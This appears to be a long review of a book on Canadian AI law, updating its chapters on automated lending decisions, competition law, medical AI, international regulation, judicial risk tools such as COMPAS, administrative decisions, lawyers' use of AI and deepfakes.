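Ontario also passed the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act in 2024. It lets the province set rules for AI in public bodies such as hospitals, school boards and children's aid societies. Much of the Act depends on regulations, so readers should check which AI provisions are in force before relying on it.

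### A refused loan in Ottawa and in Gatineau

Suppose one person in Ottawa, Ontario, and another across the river in Gatineau, Quebec, each apply to a local online lender that isn't a bank. Software refuses both applications within seconds, and no employee looks at either.

| The applicant's question | Ottawa | Gatineau |
|---|---|---|
| Must the lender say that software decided? | No specific duty | Yes, no later than when it announces the refusal |
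| Can the applicant find out why? | The applicant can ask to see and correct personal data, but has no specific right to the reasons | On request, the lender must give the data used, the reasons and the main factors |
| Can the applicant reach a person? | No specific right | Yes, an employee who is able to review the decision |
| Who enforces the privacy rules? | The federal Privacy Commissioner, who can investigate and recommend but cannot fine | Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information, which can impose penalties of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |

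If the Ottawa applicant was refused even partly because of a credit report, Ontario's Consumer Reporting Act also requires the lender to say so and, on request, to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then check the report for mistakes. This doesn't help if the report was accurate and the lender's formula was unfair. Human rights law applies in both provinces if the formula discriminates, but the applicant first has to suspect that it does.

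The Gatineau applicant's rights depend on the word "exclusively", because the duties in the table do not apply if the software recommends a refusal and an employee makes the decision. A lender could try to avoid these duties by having an employee confirm the software's recommendations without reviewing them, though the regulator might well say that the employee isn't making the decisions.

C-36's duty to explain would go further than Quebec's. According to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law*, the duty extends to systems that make predictions or recommendations, so adding an employee at the end of the process would not remove it.

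If the lender were a bank, PIPEDA would apply in both cities because the federal government regulates banks. From May 2027, the federal banking supervisor will also expect banks to manage the risks of their AI models under its Guideline E-23. But the guideline is meant to keep banks sound and doesn't give a refused applicant grounds to sue.

### Competition law after three rounds of amendments

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay a $9 million penalty after the Competition Bureau concluded that it had misled Canadians about who could see their personal information. In the competition chapter, Quaid uses this agreement to explore how far the existing rules reach. The Bureau acted on what Facebook had told its users, and controlling a large amount of data was not itself an offence. According to the abstract, there are gaps to fill.

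Pricing software shows another gap in the law. Two petrol stations commit a crime if they agree to keep prices high. But if each buys software that learns on its own that undercutting the other is unprofitable, there is no agreement to prosecute, even though drivers may pay just as much.

Parliament amended the Competition Act in 2022, 2023 and 2024, so chapter 6 is best read alongside the current text of the Act. The 2022 amendments are the most relevant to data. They included consumer privacy among the things a dominant firm's conduct can harm, and raised the maximum penalties to as much as 3% of global revenue. In 2023 Parliament abolished the rule that could allow a harmful merger if it made the companies more efficient, and in 2024 it made large mergers easier to challenge.

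Parliament also extended the rules on agreements to some agreements between firms that do not compete. The rules could now cover a contract between a landlord and the supplier of its pricing software if lessening competition was a significant purpose of the contract. They probably still do not cover software that learns to match a rival's prices without any agreement.

How much further Canada should go is open to argument. In the abstract, Quaid stresses that Canada is a small trading country next to a powerful neighbour. That could justify strict rules, because a few foreign firms can dominate a small market, or lenient ones, because Canadian firms need to grow to compete. In *Chipping In*, a paper for the C.D. Howe Institute, Schwanen (2026) wants competition policy to protect rivalry without undermining scale and investment. Quaid's interview on the Modern Law podcast, about whether the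 Act needs a complete rethink, is an easy introduction to the subject.

### Health

Régis and Flood are concerned about hospitals using bad AI tools, but also about them not using good ones. According to their abstract, uncertainty about privacy law and liability may delay useful AI, and nobody had assessed whether Canada's mix of rules could encourage good tools and deter bad ones.

A program that looks for lung tumours on scans, for example, is subject to both federal and provincial rules. Health Canada, a federal department, has to license it as a medical device. Provincial privacy law determines whether a hospital may share old scans with the developer. The professional college that licenses radiologists decides how they should use the program, and a court decides who pays if it misses a tumour. A developer who wants to sell across the country needs one federal licence but has to deal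 with different privacy laws and colleges in each province.

Device approval has changed since 2021. Under guidance Health Canada issued in 2025, manufacturers of devices that use machine learning can have certain future changes to a model authorised in advance. This is a reasonable approach to software that developers keep retraining. Some products, such as purely administrative software, fall outside device regulation. Chambers and Partners report that hospitals and clinics now use language models to summarise medical charts. A summary that leaves out an allergy can hurt a patient as badly as a misread scan, so the line between administrative and medical software matters.

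The abstract also lists Canada's reliance on self-regulating professions as a difficulty. A professional college knows the work and can issue advice faster than a legislature can pass a law. But it has power only over its members, so it can discipline a radiologist who relies on a bad program but not the company that sold it.

Liability for medical AI is hard to determine because courts compare a doctor with a reasonably careful doctor in the same field, and it is unclear when such a doctor would overrule the program. As these programs improve, refusing to use one could come to be considered careless. Most Canadian doctors are not hospital employees, so a hospital usually isn't liable for a doctor's mistake, but it may be liable for choosing a poor tool or failing to train staff. The patient might have to sue the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer to find out which was at fault. Champagne's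 amendments would have put AI systems used in health care under AIDA, and no federal statute has taken its place.

### International regulation, the EU and the United States

The details in Chapters 15 and 16 are the most dated. In *AI and International Regulation*, Geist (2020) calls his survey a picture of "a moment in time". He describes a market-led approach in the United States, a government-led one in China and a hybrid in the European Union, and predicts that countries will struggle to agree on binding rules.

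Geist's account of Canada is still largely accurate. He writes that Canada promoted itself as a leader in AI regulation but had "done little to implement strict AI regulations", relying on softer principles and general laws. The most notable exception was a directive on the federal government's own automated decisions. Six years later, Canada has a newer strategy and a voluntary code for generative AI, but still no general AI statute.

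The EU section needs replacing. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a month after the book appeared, and the Act became law in 2024. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including most that assess whether a person is creditworthy. The lender in Gatineau would face a third set of rules if it offered loans in France.

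Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. The main rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but EU institutions agreed in May to postpone many of them to December 2027, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Comparisons* (2026). That agreement still needed formal adoption, so a Canadian exporter should check the date in the EU's Official Journal.

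President Biden issued an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The US Congress has passed no general AI statute. "Market-led" is still a fair description of federal policy, but it leaves out the AI laws that some states have passed, which can apply to Canadian companies that do business there.

Castets-Renard's chapter on the EU and the United States is not on SSRN. It went to press before the AI Act was proposed, so it is now mainly useful for the history. Nizza's *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* (2025) is a later comparison of the two systems that uses computer analysis of legal texts.

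Geist's prediction about binding rules has had one real test, the first binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in 2024, and Canada signed it in February 2025. It sets out broad principles and lets each country choose how to apply them to private companies, so a country can join without adopting anything like the EU's rules, roughly as Geist expected.

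## Government decisions, courts and equality: what the chapters say and what to check

When software influences a decision about someone's visa, bail or prison classification, the decision-maker is usually a public official who owes that person a fair process. Several chapters discuss whether the process stays fair when a program does part of the work. Cofone's chapter on judges explains most fully how such programs go wrong, and much of its argument applies to other officials.

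### Will judges use AI or lose their jobs to it?

In *AI in judicial decision-making*, Cofone predicts that AI will assist judges but not replace them. Machine learning extracts patterns from data, whereas judges reason by analogy, looking for a principle that an old case and a new one share. Judges also use discretion and apply vague standards, such as what a "reasonable person" would do, which are hard to turn into code. A program trained on old rulings may also lag behind changes in social norms. Cofone therefore expects judges to hand over particular tasks, such as finding the precedent with the most similar facts.

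The prediction has held up so far. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reported that 61.6% of 112 US federal judges had used an AI tool in their work, but only 5.4% used one daily. Fewer than a quarter of the judges contacted replied, so the true figures could be quite different. The Canadian Judicial Council told judges in its 2024 guidelines not to delegate decisions to a computer program. Canada's Federal Court has said it will not use automated tools to make judgments without first consulting the public.

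The reasons behind the prediction have held up less well. Cofone writes that machine learning "cannot engage in analogical reasoning", citing a 2001 article. Language models can now do at least some of this reasoning. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish a precedent, which means showing that an earlier case differs too much to control the current one. The study reduced each trade secret case to four facts, each favouring one side. Every model found all the differences between the cases. GPT-5 was right 92% of the time about whether a lawyer could emphasize or downplay a particular difference. But when the models had to list every difference that mattered, the best model got the whole list right in only 34% of problems.

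Those models date from mid-2025 and are several generations old. The 34% came from a version of Qwen trained to reason step by step, and the version without that training scored zero. This looks like a weakness developers can reduce, not a permanent limit of machine learning. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) also disputes the older view that machines overlook new but relevant features of a case. In five experiments, some models responded to both the wording and the purpose of a rule, much as people did.

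Later results are mixed. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 free speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model nearly always followed the court's four steps. The paper calls the model's analysis shallow, though the law students who marked it gave average scores of 4 to 4.5 out of 5 for thoroughness. The model predicted 77% to 82% of the outcomes correctly, but always guessing that the state had violated the right would have scored 77%. With so few cases, the model's best score was only one case better.

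A program can also be too faithful to the rules. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the model followed precedent. In another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, AI models made no mistakes and human judges made some, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

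Posner still expects human judges to remain, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer and because courts belong to a complicated set of institutions that would be hard to reproduce. The argument about institutions is stronger than Cofone's, because better models won't weaken it.

Cofone also argues that a human always makes the decision, since somebody has to design, choose and oversee the software. That is true almost by definition, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted a judge to listen to them.

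### Trusting a program too much

A judge who ignores a useful program gains nothing from it, but Cofone thinks automation bias may be the worse problem. A judge who sees "high risk" on a report may stop weighing the other evidence, so the program's output in practice determines the decision even though the judge still has the power to disagree.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, at sentencing if they also received written warnings about its limits. The warnings are better than nothing, but judges can't learn from them how far to discount a score.

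Overruling the program does not always improve decisions either. US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment score to help decide how closely to supervise people. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018) describes a study of 58,524 people in which officers changed the risk level in almost 10% of cases, nearly always upwards. The people whose levels were changed went on to reoffend at rates that fitted their original levels. Two-thirds of the changes followed official policy, so the study only partly tested the officers' own judgment. Cofone rightly wants judges to trust software the right amount, but says little in the chapter about how they could learn to. Records of a tool's past mistakes would help them do so.

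### COMPAS and unequal errors

Cofone describes three sources of algorithmic bias. The first is people's choices about what a program should predict and which factors it should consider. The second is a sample that doesn't represent the population. The third is data that accurately describe an unequal society. For example, if police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, a program that counts past arrests will give Black people higher scores.

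Cofone's main example is COMPAS. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared risk scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Cofone presents COMPAS here as a tool for parole, but ProPublica used only pretrial scores.

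The company that sold COMPAS replied that the score was about equally accurate for both groups. Among the people it flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both figures are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in the dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though the mistake made little difference to the unequal error rates.

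ProPublica and the company could both be right. For example, a tool might flag 60% of the people who reoffend in each of two groups, and 60% of the people it flags in each group might reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 30 | 12 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Non-reoffenders it wrongly flags | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

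A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to get a bad score, though the tool is equally accurate in both groups by the company's measure. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the general formula:

wrongly flagged share = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders the tool catches. The wrongly flagged share is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 40%, for the first group and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 10%, for the second. If v and c are the same for both groups but p is different, the wrongly flagged shares must differ. In the COMPAS data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

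Better programming can't remove this conflict. A court could set a different cut-off for each group, but then two people with the same estimated risk would get different labels. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and a software company is poorly suited to make that decision.

The arithmetic doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, either. ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending, as such studies usually do. If the police treat the groups differently, both p and the company's measure of accuracy are wrong.

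### A mistake to correct and a case to add

Cofone calls the PCRA "a tool used at the federal level in Canada", but it is a US tool, so the passage is not evidence about Canadian prisons or probation.

The passage also makes the PCRA sound worse than the study behind it does. Black offenders had higher average scores in that study of 34,794 people, but a higher average alone does not prove that a test is biased. The study found little evidence of test bias, because a given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white offenders. About two-thirds of the gap in scores came from criminal history. These results deserve some caution, since one of the two researchers worked for the office that runs the tool, and the study could not detect bias in the arrests themselves.

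A more useful Canadian example, which the reprint does not cite, is the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five psychological and statistical tests that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Seven of the nine judges held that the service had broken the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which requires it to take "all reasonable steps" to keep information about prisoners accurate. The service had known of concerns about the tests for years but had not checked whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

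Ewert's Charter claims failed because there was no evidence that the tests overestimated the risk Indigenous prisoners posed, which his equality claim needed, and he had not shown that using the tests was arbitrary. Two judges would have dismissed the whole appeal because they read the duty as one to keep accurate records, not to validate tests. The Supreme Court of Canada declared that the service had broken the law, but Ewert would still have to go back to court to challenge any particular decision, as the court explained in its plain-language summary.

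The reasoning in *Ewert* could easily apply to a machine learning score, although the tests in that case were not AI. A prisoner doesn't have to prove that the score is biased if the prison service never checked. But the duty to check comes from a federal corrections statute, so it does not bind a judge who uses a score at a bail hearing.

### Secret software and partial disclosure

Someone who gets a bad score may be unable to find out why. Cofone suggests remedies that depend on why the software is opaque. If a company keeps its software secret, as the owner of COMPAS does by claiming trade secrets, a judge can order disclosure. If the public lacks the training to understand a program, experts can audit it and judges can help jurors interpret its results. If a model is too complicated for anyone to follow, Cofone suggests asking for an explanation after the decision, as is done with human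 judges, whose thinking courts can't observe either.

That last remedy is doubtful for language models, given Posner's warning about the reasons they give. In Raina and colleagues' human rights experiment, OpenAI did not reveal GPT-5.4's internal reasoning, and with the simplest instructions even the summary of that reasoning was blank in half the cases. Cofone writes in a footnote that inherently opaque models are "rare" among tools useful to judges, but this needs updating now that judges use language models.

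Disclosure can be partial. Cofone thinks defendants will often gain most from knowing which factors a score uses, such as criminal history, education and work. An expert may need the code or the whole model. If these are trade secrets, a judge can seal the documents or forbid anyone to use them outside the case.

Companies and governments also object that people will "game" a program they understand. Cofone answers that gaming can be good, since a borrower who pays off debts to improve a credit score becomes a safer borrower. Cofone adds that gaming requires detailed knowledge of the factors and how the program combines them. This is persuasive, but the chapter then gives the factors and how they are combined as an example of what a company could safely disclose. It makes more sense to reveal the factors and keep their weights private, as Cofone suggests elsewhere.

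ProPublica obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them with criminal records, without needing the code. A court could similarly order a company or agency to hand over scores and outcomes, which would expose unequal errors without revealing trade secrets.

Cofone also proposes using privacy law to prevent bias, because it controls the data developers use for training. Discrimination law usually applies after the harm and is poorly suited to systemic problems. The idea is good, but PIPEDA, the statute Cofone names, covers businesses, not courts or prisons. Strict limits on collecting data about race could also make racial bias harder to find. The accuracy duty in *Ewert* is a better Canadian model, since the claimant won on that duty but lost the equality claim.

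### Software in government offices

According to Kent, Raso argues that administrative law does not yet account for the algorithmic tools that Canadian agencies already use. Suppose a program sorts visa applications into simple and difficult ones before an officer opens them. An applicant who is refused may never learn about the sorting and so have no chance to object to it, even if the officer gives reasons for the refusal.

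The main federal rules are in the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. A department must fill in a questionnaire that places its system at one of four levels of impact. At the top two levels, a person has to make the final decision. The Directive covers software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one, so it avoids the gap in Quebec's Law 25, whose rules on automated decisions apply only to those based "exclusively" on automated processing.

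But it is an internal policy, not a statute, and it doesn't bind provinces or courts. The government has amended it since 2021, so readers should use the current text. DLA Piper's *How artificial intelligence will change administrative law* (2023) is a readable introduction to that year's version.

The Federal Court has been less demanding. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023 FC 464), a man who had been refused a work permit objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool for processing applications. The court held that an officer had made the decision, and that it had to review whether the decision was reasonable regardless of whether AI had played a part. This approach works if the officer's reasons fully explain the refusal, but it doesn't address automation bias or unfair sorting, which rather supports Raso. Anyone relying on *Haghshenas* should look up later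 cases that cite it. Tao's thesis is a good next source because it uses immigration as its case study.

### Lawyers and legal prediction

Salyzyn's chapter on legal ethics came out before generative AI made it easy for lawyers to cite nonexistent cases. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a British Columbia judge made a lawyer personally pay some of the other side's costs after she relied on two cases that ChatGPT had invented. One public tracker lists 2,203 matters involving AI "hallucinations" of this kind, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Some of the increase must come from more people using AI. In one evaluation, even specialist commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

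Lawyers' existing duties of competence and honesty to the court cover most of this, because a lawyer has to check a citation no matter how it was found. The Federal Court also requires parties to declare AI-generated content in the documents they file.

A language model can rely on a real statute but apply the wrong version of it. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine model set-ups on cases under current and older versions of statutes. All of them scored above 70% when the current version applied and below 25% when an older one did. Newer models still had trouble, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse at its highest effort setting (33%) than at its lowest (41%). A lawyer who asks a chatbot about a 2021 merger could easily get an answer based on today's Competition Act.

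Salyzyn's other question, whether people may use legal AI without a lawyer, matters most to those who can't afford one. Provinces generally allow only licensed people to practise law, and a tool that gives legal advice can come close to doing so. In 2021 the Law Society of Ontario approved a pilot that lets some providers of legal technology serve the public under its supervision.

Alschner's chapter on legal analytics is a good starting point for software that predicts rulings. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four language models on every case the US Supreme Court heard and decided in its 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects surprisingly well, but the usual measures made them look better than they were. A buyer should therefore ask how often a simple guess would have been right, since in the European cases above it did almost as well as the model.

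### Human rights and equality by design

Krishnamurthy's chapter is about which human rights AI can threaten. Canadian discrimination law covers effects as well as intentions, so a rejected job applicant can win without showing that anyone meant to discriminate, though the employer may be able to justify its method. Cofone, drawing largely on American scholarship, finds it difficult to classify biased samples and social bias as indirect discrimination. That seems too pessimistic for Canada, where proof is the bigger difficulty, as Ewert found.

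In November 2024 the Ontario Human Rights Commission and the Law Commission of Ontario published an impact assessment that helps organisations check an AI system for discrimination and plan how to reduce it. Using it is voluntary, so it will most help people whose employer or landlord already wants to be fair.

Amani's "equality by design" would move this work to when programmers build the system. A program is much easier to change then than after thousands of people have received scores. But programmers still have to know which kind of equality to build in. In the example of the two groups, a tool that catches the same share of reoffenders in each group can either be equally accurate among the people it flags or wrongly flag equal shares of harmless people, but not both. Legislators who adopt Amani's idea would need to choose between these kinds of equality or specify who makes the choice.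 *Ewert* offers some guidance, since the majority rejected the assumption that treating all offenders the same way is always fair.

### Deepfakes and other abuse

Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a former partner commits what Bailey and co-authors call direct violence, and the criminal law can punish that person. Their abstract also describes structural violence, such as when a company profiles people for profit and harms whole groups. They think criminal law alone is not enough because such cases may have no individual wrongdoer to prosecute. Their point about remedies doesn't depend on calling profiling "violence", which is a strong word for it.

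The law on direct abuse has developed since 2021. The Criminal Code has prohibited sharing intimate images without consent since 2015, but it defined them as recordings of a real person in private circumstances, a definition that fits deepfakes poorly. The government introduced Bill C-16 in December 2025 to extend the offence to deepfakes. Anyone using the chapter for a real case should check whether that change has come into force and, if so, whether it did before the person shared the image. Sexual deepfakes of children fall under the child pornography provisions, and in 2023 a Quebec court sentenced a man for making them.

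A victim may care more about getting the image taken down than about a prosecution. British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act, in force since January 2024, covers altered images and lets the Civil Resolution Tribunal order people and websites to remove them. Other provinces have their own statutes. Bill C-34 would come closer to what Bailey and co-authors want, because it would require platforms to reduce harm before a victim complains.
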